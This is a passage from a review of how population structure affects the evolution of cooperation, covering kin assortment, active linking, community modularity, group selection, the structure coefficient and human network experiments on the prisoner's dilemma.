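Cooperators can invade from small numbers if assortment persists when they are rare. This happens in the model that Iyer and Killingback use, where assortment is a fixed number r. The idea comes from the biologist Alan Grafen, who analysed contests between relatives in 1979.

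*Evolution of Behavior in Family Games* (Bergstrom, 2000) describes a dispute over how to analyse games between relatives. John Maynard Smith proposed adding r times the relative's payoff to a player's own, where r is their relatedness. Grafen objected that this can give the wrong answer, because relatives are also more likely to play the same strategy. In his version, a player's fitness is r times its payoff against its own type plus (1 − r) times its average payoff against the population. Maynard Smith's measure counts the help a player gives to relatives, while Grafen's counts the help it receives from them. The two measures agree in the donation game but can disagree when the benefit of one player's help depends on what the other does.

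With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a rare cooperator in Grafen's model earns 3r on average and the defectors earn 1, so cooperators can invade if r > 1/3. A rare defector earns r + 5(1 − r) and the cooperators earn 3, so defectors can invade if r < 1/2. Between these values the two types coexist. At r = 0.4, for example, the population settles at one third cooperators from any starting mix. Each type's fitness is still linear in x, so at most one mix gives the two types equal fitness, and cooperators don't need a minimum starting share to spread.

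Assortment among siblings can persist when cooperators are rare. Suppose a new gene makes its carriers cooperate with siblings, and one copy of the gene is enough. While the gene is rare, nearly every carrier has exactly one parent who also carries it. If parents are monogamous, each of the carrier's siblings then has a 1/2 chance of having inherited it, however rare the gene is. Bergstrom also considers siblings who share a mother and, with probability s, a father. The chance is then 1/4 + s/4. For b = 3 and c = 1, the gene can spread if this chance exceeds 1/3, which requires more than a third of such siblings to share a father.

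Partner choice does not have the same effect, even without the labelling errors of Bergstrom's model. In Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Hauert's *Positive and negative selective assortment*, each player looks at k random candidates and picks one of its own type if there is one. A cooperator finds another cooperator with probability 1 − (1 − x)ᵏ, which falls to zero as cooperators become rare. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, the balances are at 21% and 79% cooperators when players choose between two candidates, and at 4% and 96% when they choose among ten. The lower balance is again the share that cooperators must exceed to spread.

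### Active linking as a source of unequal rates

Taylor and Nowak take the three rates as given. In 2006, Pacheco, Traulsen and Nowak, in *Co-evolution of strategy and structure in complex networks with dynamical linking*, derived such rates from a process they call active linking, in which players keep forming and breaking ties. Each player has a propensity α to form links, and a missing link between players i and j forms at rate αᵢαⱼ. An existing link breaks at rate γᵢⱼ, which depends on the strategies at its two ends. Over time, formation and breakage balance, and the fraction of possible links that exist at any moment is

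φᵢⱼ = αᵢαⱼ / (αᵢαⱼ + γᵢⱼ).

In their main example, everyone has α = 0.4. Links between two cooperators break at rate 0.1, links between two defectors at 0.32 and mixed links at 0.8. This leaves 62% of the possible links between cooperators active, 33% of those between defectors and 17% of the mixed ones. In Taylor and Nowak's terms, r₁ is 3.7 and r₃ is 2.

Pacheco and colleagues sum payoffs over links instead of averaging them. If links change much faster than strategies, each player's payoff is then the same as in a well-mixed population where every entry of the payoff table is multiplied by the matching φ. In the donation game, this means that a cooperator gets (b − c)φ(CC) from each cooperator in the population and a defector gets bφ(CD). Cooperating becomes the better reply to a cooperator if

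1 − φ(CD)/φ(CC) > c/b.

The left side corresponds to relatedness in Hamilton's rule. In the example it is 0.73, which is above the threshold of 0.5 for b = 1 and c = 0.5.

Summing also changes what happens when defectors are rare. In a population of 100, a lone defector has about 16 links to cooperators and earns about 16, while each cooperator has about 60 links and earns about 30. The defector earns twice as much per link but has too few links to match a cooperator's total. Full cooperation is therefore stable, which is impossible in Taylor and Nowak's model.

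A lone cooperator still fails because it loses 0.5 on each of its roughly 16 links to defectors, for a total of about −8, while the defectors get roughly zero. The game has become a coordination game, in which the more common type tends to win. With these numbers, cooperators take over if they start above roughly 37% of the population and die out otherwise.

For this to work, mixed links must break faster than links between cooperators, and the difference must be larger when more of the possible links are active. With b = 3 and c = 1, mixed links must break at least twice as fast if half of the possible links between cooperators are active, and at least six times as fast if 90% are. When new links form very quickly, defectors soon replace the partners they lose.

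Pacheco and colleagues tested the theory with 100 players, half of them cooperators and all linked to each other at the start. Cooperators nearly always took over when linking was fast, but lost when it was slow because strategies spread before the network could change. The formulas were derived for extreme linking speeds but were also accurate at much less extreme ones. If the population starts on a sparse network and links change slowly, the results for fixed networks apply instead. The review *Coevolutionary games* (2009) describes a gradual transition between the two cases.

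### Active linking with averaged payoffs

Cooperators succeed in that example partly because they have more links. If players averaged their payoffs, Taylor and Nowak's condition for b = 1 and c = 0.5 would require r₁r₃ to exceed 9. In the example it is only 7.4, so defectors would win from any starting mix.

*Evolution of cooperation is a robust outcome in the prisoner's dilemma* (Yoshino and Masuda, 2010) nevertheless found that cooperators can survive with averaged payoffs. It used the same payoffs and breaking rates but lowered α to 0.15. The network then has fewer links, and differences in how fast links break have more effect on which ones exist. This raises r₁r₃ to about 16. In simulations with 100 players, cooperators survived if linking was fast and enough players cooperated at the start, though cooperation was slightly harder to maintain than with summed payoffs. On fixed networks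 with hubs, by contrast, averaging removes the cooperators' advantage.

Yoshino and Masuda then swapped two of the breaking rates, so that links between cooperators broke about three times as fast as links between defectors. Cooperators still survived, but under a narrower range of conditions. This may be because, in Taylor and Nowak's formulas, the swap leaves r₁r₃ unchanged, so coexistence remains possible, but raises the share of cooperators needed at the start from about 17% to 36%. These figures are only a guide, because the simulated players copied their neighbours rather than random members of the population.

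In the same simulations, cooperators did well under death-birth updating but rarely under birth-death updating. Birth-death updating thus hindered cooperation even when links could change, as it does on fixed networks.

### How realistic the rates are

Active linking requires more of players than fixed networks do. How long a link lasts must depend on how the partner behaves, which is a mild form of recognition, though players need no memory of past partners. This is plausible for people and for animals that leave a partner who gives nothing back, but less so for organisms that cannot move away.

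The model may also underestimate cooperation. Two players form a link at a rate equal to the product of their individual propensities, so they cannot seek out cooperators in particular, and all the sorting comes from breaking links. *Enabling Imitation-Based Cooperation in Dynamic Social Networks* (2022) notes that this conflicts with empirical results, in which people prefer to befriend cooperators. Such a preference would increase assortment for a given mix of cooperators and defectors, but a lone cooperator would still have no other cooperator to befriend.

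The rates at which links are broken may also evolve. A cooperator gains by quickly leaving a defector, who gains if the link lasts. In *The evolution of prompt reaction to adverse ties*, Van Segbroeck, Santos and colleagues (2008) let the willingness to cut bad ties evolve together with cooperation. They found an arms race between cooperators and defectors over how quickly they adjust their ties.

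## Networks divided into communities

People and social animals often form communities, which are groups with many links inside them and few to the outside. Most interactions then stay within a community, so cooperators can meet each other more often without recognising anyone or cutting ties. Communities help cooperation in many models, but usually because they limit how many neighbours each player has, which a network without communities can do equally well.

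### Measuring modularity

Modularity measures how far links fall within communities rather than between them, compared with chance. For a given division of a network into communities, it is

Q = Σ [L_s/L − (D_s/2L)²],

where the sum runs over the communities, L is the number of links in the network, L_s is the number of links inside community s, and D_s is the sum of its members' degrees. The first term is the share of links that fall inside the community. The second is the share one would expect if everyone kept their degree but linked at random.

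A network of two groups of three players, with every possible link inside each group and one link between the groups, has seven links. Each group contains three of them, and the degrees in each group add up to 7, so Q = 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²] ≈ 0.36. Treating all six players as a single community gives Q = 0. With g equal communities, Q can't exceed 1 − 1/g, which is 0.5 for two communities.

### Joining communities that fail on their own

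A clique is a group in which everyone is linked to everyone else, like a small well-mixed population, so selection never favours cooperation in it. In *Conjoining uncooperative societies facilitates evolution of cooperation*, Fotouhi, Momeni and colleagues (2018) used the coalescence-time formula to calculate the effect of joining cliques, assuming death-birth updating, weak selection and averaged payoffs. A single link between two cliques of n players makes the critical benefit-to-cost ratio positive, at almost exactly n². For two cliques of ten, the ratio changes from −9 to 99.9.

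To see why one link matters, suppose that one clique of ten consists of cooperators and the other of defectors, with b = 3 and c = 1. The cooperator at the joining link has nine cooperating neighbours out of ten and earns 1.7. The defector at the other end has one cooperating neighbour out of ten and earns 0.3. If that defector dies, the cooperator competes with nine defectors, which earn 0, to fill its place. If the cooperator dies instead, the defector competes with nine cooperators, which earn 2. Cooperation is therefore more likely than defection to cross the link.

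A newcomer still has to spread through a clique of the other type, where defectors have the advantage. With only two cliques, a larger benefit b helps cooperators cross the link almost exactly as much as it hurts them inside the cliques, so b has to be very large to outweigh the cost.

Cooperation evolves more easily with more cliques. If m large cliques of n players each have one link to a central player, the critical ratio is about n × m/(m − 2), which grows in proportion to n rather than n². For four cliques of ten players, it is 19.6.

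Joining helps cooperation much more when the communities are stars. When payoffs are averaged, a single star never favours cooperation, because the outer players that compete to replace a dead hub all received the same benefit from it. If a link joins the hubs of two large stars, each hub also competes to replace the other. A hub from a cooperating star earns nearly b − c, while the defecting outer players it competes against earn 0. Once its offspring becomes the other star's hub, the new hub's offspring replace any outer player that dies, without competition.

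*Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* gives a critical ratio of 5/2 for two large, equal stars joined at their hubs. The ratio is 3 if the link runs from a hub to an outer player. If the link joins two outer players, the ratio is 14/5 according to the paper's appendix and the general formula of Fotouhi and colleagues, although a figure in the paper gives 3. For m stars with every pair of hubs linked, the ratio is (3m − 1)/(2m − 2), which is 2 for three stars and close to 3/2 for many. A critical ratio below the average degree, which is about 2 here, is rare. The ratio is higher when the stars are unequal. Joining the hubs of two stars gives 4.5 if one has ten times as many outer players as the other.

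### Modularity or fewer neighbours?

These comparisons change several things at once. Joining two cliques raises modularity, but it also doubles the population while leaving nearly everyone with the same number of neighbours. On regular networks, doubling the population is enough to explain the improvement.

*Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* includes an exact formula for equal communities in which everyone inside a community is linked with weight 1 and players in different communities are linked with a smaller weight m. As m approaches zero, the critical ratio for g communities of s players each becomes

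(gs − 2)(s − 1) / (gs − 2s + 2).

This is the formula for an ordinary regular network, (N − 2)/(N/k − 2), with N = gs players and k = s − 1 neighbours. A population divided into communities therefore has the same critical ratio as a regular network of the same size and degree without communities. The table shows this for communities of ten, where each player has nine neighbours.

| Communities of ten | Maximum modularity | Critical ratio, weakly linked communities | Critical ratio, any regular network of the same size with nine neighbours |
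|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −9 | −9 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 81 | 81 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 21 | 21 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 9.1 | 9.1 |

Modularity rises down the table and the critical ratio falls, but only because nine neighbours become a smaller part of the population.

Links between communities hurt cooperation because they give each player more effective neighbours. In a network of ten communities with ten players each, the critical ratio rises quickly as players spend more of their time outside their own community.

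| Share of interactions outside the community | Modularity | Critical ratio |
|---|---|---|
| almost none | 0.90 | 10.8 |
| 9% | 0.81 | 13.6 |
| 33% | 0.57 | 32 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 93 |
| 65% | 0.25 | none |

So sparse links between communities are better for cooperation than dense ones, as Fotouhi and colleagues also found on random networks. But this comparison doesn't hold the effective number of neighbours or modularity fixed.

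Networks with the same modularity can have very different critical ratios. Suppose two cliques of 100 players are joined directly, through one intermediary (a "broker"), or through a chain of two brokers. All three networks have a modularity of 0.4999 when split in the middle, but the formulas of Fotouhi and colleagues give a critical ratio of 10,000 for the direct link, about 4,030 for one broker and about 360 for two. The two brokers are neighbours and each has only one other contact, so they form a strong pair. If one of them picks a random neighbour, that neighbour picks it back about a quarter of the time, compared with 1% of the time for a single broker.

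Modularity and the critical ratio can even rise together. When two cliques joined by a single link grow from three players each to ten, modularity increases from 0.36 to 0.49 and the critical ratio increases from 8.9 to 99.9.

The clustering coefficient does not explain the results either. Fotouhi and colleagues joined two complete bipartite networks, in which players are split into two sets and each player is linked to everyone in the other set but to nobody in their own. Such a network has no triangles. With 40 players in total and ten in each set, the critical ratio is 19.3, compared with 400 for two joined cliques of 20, which are full of triangles. The number of neighbours accounts for nearly all of this difference. Players have about ten neighbours in the bipartite networks and about 19 in the cliques, and regular networks of 40 players with these degrees have ratios of 19 and 361.

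These results concern the donation game under weak selection. Triangles can affect cooperation in group games, or when players copy with little noise, so communities might affect it in those cases too. On networks with unequal degrees, the critical ratio also depends on how the links are arranged. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* shows six-player networks with the same list of degrees but different critical ratios. Modularity might therefore affect the critical ratio on such networks, but these examples do not establish that it does.

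### Simulations and friendship networks

Fotouhi and colleagues also calculated critical ratios for two large sets of random 100-player networks. The first set contained 100,000 networks with unequal degrees and communities of unequal size. The second contained a million networks, each generated from a probability of a link within a community and a probability of a link between communities, both drawn at random between 0 and 1. In both sets, the critical ratio was lower on average when modularity was higher. In the first set, it was also lower at a given modularity when there were more communities.

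However, they did not hold the number of neighbours fixed. For example, a network might have four communities of 25 players, with half of the possible links inside each community present. If half of the possible links between communities are also present, players have about 50 neighbours on average. If only 2% of them are, modularity is much higher, but players have only about 13 or 14 neighbours on average. Dividing a population of fixed size into more communities also tends to leave each player with fewer neighbours.

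Other simulations also link modularity to cooperation, but they do not establish the cause. Marcoux and Lusseau (*Network modularity promotes cooperation*, 2013) simulated a two-player prisoner's dilemma on artificial social networks and found that modularity favoured cooperation. Gianetto and Heydari (*Network Modularity is essential for evolution of cooperation under uncertainty*, 2015) compared modularity with several other network properties, including degree and clustering, and found that modularity had the largest effect on cooperation. Their players had strategies with separate components for trust, reciprocity and forgiveness and could respond to how a partner had behaved, so the result may not apply to players who always cooperate or always defect.

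*Mesoscopic structure conditions the emergence of cooperation on social networks* (Lozano, Arenas and Sánchez, 2008) simulated the prisoner's dilemma on two real social networks. Cooperation levels differed greatly between the two, and the networks' global properties did not easily explain the difference. Lozano and colleagues attributed it to the internal structure of the communities and the links between them, and found similar patterns on artificial networks with communities. A modularity score does not capture that internal structure. For example, joining two cliques gives a very high critical ratio and joining two stars gives a low one, even though both networks can have a modularity near 0.5.

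Fotouhi and colleagues split four friendship networks into two communities each and compared every community with the whole network.

| Network | People | Critical ratios of the two communities | Critical ratio of the whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth-grade class | 24 | −11 and −39 | 41 |
| Fifth-grade class | 22 | −23 and −47 | 19 |
| High school | 37 | 10 and 18 | 7.9 |
| Karate club | 34 | 14.5 and 11.5 | 7.5 |

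In every case, the whole network supports cooperation better than its separate communities do. In the two school classes, cooperation could not succeed in either community alone. This does not show that modularity is the reason, because splitting a network in two also halves its population while removing relatively few links. A regular network of 34 people with five friends each, slightly more than the karate club's average, has a critical ratio of 6.7. The actual club, which has communities and unequal numbers of friends, has a somewhat higher critical ratio.

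### Groups that grow and split

On a network, a cooperating community can expand only by sending out one offspring at a time. In 2006, Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak studied a model in which whole groups can also reproduce. At each step, one individual from the whole population reproduces, with probability proportional to its payoff, and its offspring joins the same group. When a group reaches its maximum size n, it usually loses a random member. With a small probability q, it instead splits in two and another group, chosen at random, disappears, so the number of groups stays at m. Each cooperator gives up c to provide a benefit b that the other members of its group share.

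Without migration, selection favours cooperation if

b/c > 1 + n/m.

With groups of up to ten and 50 groups, the benefit must exceed 1.2 times the cost. This threshold assumes weak selection, many large groups, and splitting so rare that one type takes over each group before the next split. The exact threshold under weak selection replaces the number of groups, m, with m − 2, which gives 1.21 here.

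The condition combines cooperators' disadvantage within groups with their advantage between groups. For example, with b = 1.5, c = 1 and selection strength δ = 0.01, a lone cooperator has about a 9.5% chance of taking over its group of ten, compared with 10% for a neutral mutant. If it succeeds, its group grows faster than the others and splits more often, so the group has a 2.2% chance of taking over all 50 groups, compared with 2% for a neutral group. The lone cooperator's overall chance of taking over the population is 0.213%, compared with 0.2% for a neutral mutant.

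Fifty weakly linked communities of ten have a critical ratio of 9.3, even though the groups are the same size as in Traulsen and Nowak's model. Cooperators in these communities face the disadvantage within groups again each time they enter another community. In Traulsen and Nowak's model they face it only once, because a cooperating group that splits replaces a whole group in one step. This group replacement also explains why cooperation can succeed in the model although individuals reproduce much as they do under birth-death updating, which never favours cooperation on a regular network.

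Migration makes cooperation harder. If an offspring moves to another group with probability λ, the condition becomes approximately b/c > 1 + n/m + λ/q. When migration and splitting are equally likely, the required b/c rises from 1.2 to 2.2.

Traulsen and Nowak presented group selection as a mechanism separate from kin selection. Lehmann, Keller and colleagues (2007), in *Group selection and kin selection*, derived the same condition using kin selection methods, so the dispute is partly about what to call the mechanism. Because one type takes over each group before it splits, the members of a group all descend from a recent common ancestor, and their relatedness is 1.

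Lehmann and colleagues also tested how much the result depends on the life cycle. In their second model, all adults reproduce at once and then die, and groups split in every generation. The last term then becomes 2nλ. With ten members per group, 50 groups and 1% migration, the benefit must exceed 1.4 times the cost. They conclude that the condition has the same form across a wide range of life cycles, as long as groups compete only with other groups, and at random. If individuals compete locally instead, competition between relatives can cancel part or all of the benefit.

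Group selection models generally let every group compete equally with every other, as *The cancellation effect at the group level* notes, but this may be unrealistic. If groups compete mainly with nearby groups, a cooperative group will often face other cooperative groups, which are harder to displace.

### The structure coefficient σ

The critical benefit-to-cost ratio describes only the donation game. For any game with payoffs R, S, T and P, weak selection favours cooperation over defection if

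σR + S > T + σP.

The structure coefficient σ depends on the population structure and the update rule, but not on the payoffs. In the donation game, the condition becomes σ(b − c) − c > b, so the critical ratio is (σ + 1)/(σ − 1) when σ is above 1. One can therefore calculate σ from the ratio.

| Structure | Critical ratio | σ |
|---|---|---|
| One clique of ten | −9 | 0.80 |
| Two weakly linked cliques of ten | 81 | 1.03 |
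| Ten weakly linked cliques of ten | 10.8 | 1.20 |
| Two large stars joined at the hubs | 2.5 | 2.33 |
| Three large stars joined at the hubs | 2 | 3 |

With Axelrod and Hamilton's payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, cooperation needs σ > 2.5. Of the structures in the table, only the three joined stars meet this condition.

Selection can still favour cooperation in milder games when σ is close to 1. If R = 5, T = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, cooperating is the better reply to a cooperator. Selection then favours cooperation even in a large well-mixed population, because R + S = 5 is greater than T + P = 4.

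Tang, Li and colleagues (2012), in *The σ law of evolutionary dynamics in community-structured populations*, interpret σ as how many times more often players interact with their own type than with the other type. They studied equal communities with migration so rare that a newcomer's type takes over a community or disappears before the next migrant arrives. Under this interpretation, when half of the population cooperates, average payoffs are proportional to σR + S for cooperators and T + σP for defectors. This is Taylor and Nowak's model with r₁ = r₃ = σ. In the donation game, cooperators and defectors coexist in that model when r > (b + c)/(b − c), which is the same as the condition on σ.

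Even when players don't choose their partners, communities can produce the unequal interaction rates that Taylor and Nowak assumed. A well-mixed community of n players has a σ of 1 − 2/n, which is below 1, so any σ above 1 must come from the separation between communities.

### When communities protect defectors or slow change

A community of defectors is also hard for cooperators to take over. With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.01, a cooperator that arrives in a clique of nine defectors has a 9.5% chance of taking it over, while a defector that arrives among nine cooperators has a 10.5% chance. Cooperation can still spread if cooperating communities send out enough extra offspring, but with two communities of ten, this requires a very large benefit.

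Cooperation is even harder to favor when the communities differ in size. For 20 players in two weakly linked communities, the formula in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* gives a critical benefit-to-cost ratio of 81 if the communities have 10 players each, 102 if they have 11 and 9, and 422 if they have 12 and 8. If they have 13 and 7, no benefit is large enough. In general, cooperation can be favored only if the sizes differ by less than the square root of the total population.

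Sparse links between communities also slow evolution. Suppose a single link joins a clique of ten cooperators to a clique of ten defectors. One death in ten removes a player at the link, and the player at the other end fills the vacancy about one time in ten. The newcomer's type then takes over the clique about one time in ten. It therefore takes about 1,000 deaths, or 50 per player, for one type to take over both cliques. For cliques of 100, it takes about a million deaths, or 5,000 per player. Contacts in a real population may change long before then.

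Under birth-death updating, equal communities do not help at all if every player has the same total link weight, however modular the network is.

Dividing a population into groups can also reduce cooperation when players can respond to what a partner did before. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* models this with 120 players in total. Dividing them into groups increased cooperation at a benefit of 1.5, reduced it at 3 and made no difference at 6.

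## Experiments with people on networks

In most of the models described so far, players keep one strategy until they die or copy a neighbour. People may behave differently, because they can remember what others did, anticipate what they will do and change their minds. To test this, researchers have volunteers play a prisoner's dilemma for money over linked computers. In each round, players usually make one choice that applies to all their neighbours. They then see what their neighbours did and, in many of the experiments, how much those neighbours earned. In a control treatment, everyone gets new neighbours after every round. If a fixed network helps cooperation, people should cooperate less in the control.

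### Lattices and a network with hubs

In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) divided 400 German students into groups of 16. Each group played 25 rounds on a 4×4 grid whose edges wrapped around, so everyone had four neighbours. Two cooperators earned €0.30 each and two defectors €0.10 each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned €0.40 and the cooperator nothing. This is a donation game in which the benefit is three times the cost, with €0.10 added to every payoff.

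In the first round, 70.0% of players cooperated in the 15 groups with fixed neighbours and 70.6% in the 10 groups with changing neighbours. Cooperation then declined in both treatments, with no significant difference between them, and stable clusters of cooperators did not form. Theory gives little reason to expect any other result at this benefit, because with four neighbours b/c would have to exceed 4 in a large population, or 7 by the exact formula for 16 players.

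Helbing and Yu (2010), in *The Future of Social Experimenting*, objected that 25 rounds might be too few. In their simulations with self-interaction, average payoffs recovered only after about 40 rounds, so they recommended running at least 60 rounds or choosing payoffs that would make the recovery happen sooner.

In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (2010), Grujić, Fosco and colleagues ran a longer and larger experiment that stayed close to Nowak and May's model. They placed 169 students in Madrid on a 13×13 grid, each with eight neighbours. A cooperator earned 7 cents from another cooperator, a defector earned 10 cents from a cooperator, and nobody earned anything from a defector. In Nowak and May's notation, b is 10/7, or about 1.43, which is low enough for a 3×3 block of cooperators to spread in all directions. When Grujić and colleagues simulated this grid with players who copy the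 best scorer, cooperation ended either at zero or close to 100%.

Students played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, then 60 with changing neighbours as a control, and then 58 with a new set of fixed neighbours. In the first part, cooperation started above 50%, fell, and levelled off after about 25 rounds. It stayed around 20% throughout the control, then rose to 32% at the start of the third part and fell again. Fixed neighbours encouraged students to try cooperating, but made little difference to the level at which cooperation settled.

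The largest of these experiments also tested hubs. Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues had 1,229 pupils at 42 Spanish schools play at the same time in December 2011 (*Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, 2012). They placed 625 pupils on a 25×25 grid where each had four neighbours, and 604 on a network where each had 2 to 16. The payoffs had the same proportions as in the Madrid experiment. Over 51 rounds, cooperation fell almost identically on both networks, quickly from about 60% to 40%, then slowly to about 30%. Pupils with more neighbours did not cooperate significantly more or less than others, although there were too few hubs to measure this well.

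This result contradicts the prediction that hubs strongly promote cooperation, but it does not fully test the mechanism behind that prediction. In Santos and Pacheco's simulations, the advantage of hubs depends on adding up payoffs across links. The pupils never saw the large totals that are supposed to make hubs influential, because they were shown their neighbours' payoffs per link so that they could not work out how many links a neighbour had.

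Who occupies the hubs may matter too. *Coordination of network heterogeneity and individual preferences promotes collective fairness* (2025) reports experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and another accepts or rejects it. Proposals became fairer when people with a strong preference for fairness held the best-connected positions. The Spanish pupils received their positions at random.

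### Stable cooperation on rings

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, argued that most earlier experiments had failed because the benefit was too small for the number of neighbours. They placed players on rings and linked each player to the two, four or six nearest neighbours. Cooperating cost 10 points per neighbour and gave each neighbour 20, 40 or 60 points.

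In a laboratory experiment, 109 Yale students played 50 rounds in groups of about eight. Each student had two neighbours, and the benefit of cooperating was six times the cost. Cooperation stayed high when neighbours were fixed and declined when they changed. The difference was statistically significant in the second half of the game (P = 0.039).

Rand and colleagues had 1,163 people play 15 rounds online in groups of about 24. They tested all nine combinations of benefit and number of neighbours, with four groups for each. Cooperation stabilised in the second half of the game in the three combinations where the benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c, exceeded the number of neighbours, k. It kept falling in the other six, and it also fell in the first three when neighbours changed every round. Assortment, measured as the p − q of the assortment condition, was significantly above zero only when b/c exceeded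 k. Defectors earned significantly more than cooperators unless b/c exceeded k.

The results of Rand and colleagues are good evidence that a fixed network can sustain cooperation among people, but weaker evidence that the exact condition is b/c > k. After they accounted for the general tendency of larger benefits to increase cooperation, the difference in final-round cooperation between combinations with b/c > k and the others was only just significant (P = 0.047). Because b/c and k took only the values 2, 4 and 6, the results fit a threshold of k + 1 as well as one of k.

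### Whether the results conflict

To compare games that are not donation games, Rand and colleagues convert their payoffs into an equivalent benefit-to-cost ratio,

(T + R − P − S) / (T + P − R − S),

which equals b/c in the donation game. For payoffs of 10, 7, 0 and 0, it is 17/3, or about 5.7.

| Experiment | Players | Fixed network | Neighbours | b/c or equivalent | Rounds with fixed neighbours | Stable high cooperation |
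|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 400 | 4×4 grid | 4 | 3 | 25 | no |
| Grujić and colleagues | 169 | 13×13 grid | 8 | 5.7 | 47 and 58 | no |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues | 625 | 25×25 grid | 4 | 5.7 | 51 | no |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues | 604 | with hubs | 3.1 on average | 5.7 | 51 | no |
| Rand and colleagues, laboratory | 109 | ring | 2 | 6 | 50 | yes |
| Rand and colleagues, online | 1,163 | ring | 2, 4 or 6 | 2, 4 or 6 | 15 | only if b/c > k |

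The first two experiments do not conflict with the ring results, since b/c was below k in both. *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* (Suri and Watts, 2011) found that the shape of the network had no significant effect on contributions. This does not conflict with the ring results either, since players had five neighbours and an effective b/c of only 2.7.

The Spanish school experiment conflicts with the rule. Rand and colleagues point out that it included only one network of each kind and that pupils may experiment more than adults. The small number of networks is a limited objection, because a grid of 625 players has room for many separate clusters, and none of them noticeably raised cooperation. Differences in the game may matter more, because defecting from inside a cluster of cooperators was more tempting in the school experiment. A pupil surrounded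 by four cooperators could raise their payoff from 28 to 40 by defecting, a gain of 43%, compared with 20% to 33% in the three successful ring combinations.

*Explaining human cooperation through a dual mechanism of individual and social learning* (2025) still describes the experimental evidence as mixed, with opposite results under similar conditions. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents* (2025) reran the ring design with language models as players and did not reproduce the stable cooperation, but this is weak evidence about people. Easley and Guilfoos (2026) registered an experiment for June and July 2026, *Cooperation in a Public Goods Game Across Network Structures*, that randomly assigns people to different networks.

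### How people decide

Lattice models usually assume that players copy successful neighbours. The simplest version of this rule, copying the best scorer, accounted for 62% of choices in the first round of the German experiment, not much better than the 50% expected from a coin toss. Players also switched strategy when none of their neighbours was using the other one. Cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated defected 28% of the time in the next round, though there were only 45 such cases. Defectors whose neighbours all defected switched to cooperation 25% of the time.

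Traulsen and colleagues reproduced the decline in cooperation by assuming that players either copy the best scorer or choose at random, and that the share of random choices falls from 76% at first to about 30% by the last round. With so much randomness, fixed and changing neighbours give almost the same result. Far less randomness nearly eliminated cooperation in some of the lattice simulations.

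Grujić and colleagues found that much of this apparent randomness follows a pattern. More than 70% of the choices in Madrid matched those of the best-scoring neighbour, but the figure was about the same after they shuffled the players' positions in the data, so chance can explain it. No student reported copying the best neighbour either. What did predict a student's choice was how many neighbours had cooperated in the last round, together with the student's own last move:

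- After cooperating, students were more likely to cooperate again if more of their neighbours had cooperated. In the third part of the experiment, the probability was above 50% if at least three of the eight had.
- After defecting, students rarely cooperated, and slightly less often if more of their neighbours had cooperated.

Grujić and colleagues call this moody conditional cooperation. They classified 125 of the 169 students this way in the first part and 91 in the third. Nearly all the others defected most or all of the time. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found the same behaviour on both of their networks, and the payoff differences that pupils saw did not predict what they did next.

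This contradicts an assumption of Nowak and May's model, in which clusters of cooperators can grow only because players copy successful neighbours. If people ignore their neighbours' earnings, a cluster's high earnings will not lead nearby defectors to cooperate. Being surrounded by cooperators does not make defectors more likely to cooperate either.

A rough calculation shows why the network then matters so little. Suppose that people who cooperated do so again with probability 0.35 + 0.45f, where f is the share of their neighbours who cooperated, and that people who defected switch to cooperation with probability 0.15. These numbers are invented, but they produce the pattern seen in Madrid. If people's choices are independent of their neighbours', a share x of cooperators becomes

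x(0.35 + 0.45x) + 0.15(1 − x)

in the next round. Starting from 55%, cooperation falls to 40%, 30% and 25%, and settles at 21%. The number of neighbours does not appear in the formula. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) reached the same conclusion for a mix of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators, who cooperated equally often in a well-mixed population and on very different networks.

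A simpler process, learning from one's own payoffs, may explain moody conditional cooperation. Suppose a player in Madrid is satisfied with 25 cents per round, repeats a move that earns more and tends to change one that earns less. With six cooperating neighbours, a cooperator earns 42 cents and a defector 60, so both repeat their move. With two, they earn 14 and 20, so both tend to switch. Having more cooperating neighbours therefore makes cooperators more likely to cooperate again and defectors more likely to defect again. *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin* reproduces the observed behaviour with a model of this kind and finds that population structure hardly matters. In *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014), reinforcement learning was the only update rule tested that reproduced all the experimental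 results.

The ring experiments fit a rule derived for players who copy successful neighbours, which is puzzling if people ignore their neighbours' earnings. Part of the explanation may be that people try other strategies less often when b/c is high. On the rings, cooperators surrounded by cooperators defected 14.1% of the time when b/c was at most k, but 5.1% when it was larger. Clusters of cooperators then lasted longer, whatever the players' reasons for continuing to cooperate.

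Rand and colleagues suggest another possibility, that people keep cooperating as long as they do not lose by it. When b/c exceeds k, one cooperating neighbour covers the full cost of cooperating, so these people continue. This can't be the whole explanation, because in the Madrid and school experiments a cooperator could never earn less than zero, and cooperation still declined.

### Cutting and forming ties

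Cooperation is much easier to sustain when people can change their neighbours. In *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011) recruited people online, placed them in groups of about 20, and linked a fifth of the possible pairs at the start. A cooperator gave up 50 points per neighbour, and each neighbour received 100. Each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so games lasted five rounds on average.

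*Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (Jordan, Rand and colleagues, 2013) compares fixed networks with networks that players could change. In two of the treatments, software picked pairs of players at random after each round. One player in each pair learned what the other had just done and could then break their link, or form one if they had none. Cooperation declined on fixed networks and when the software picked 10% of pairs per round, but remained stable when it picked 30%. Players tended to break links with defectors and form links with cooperators.

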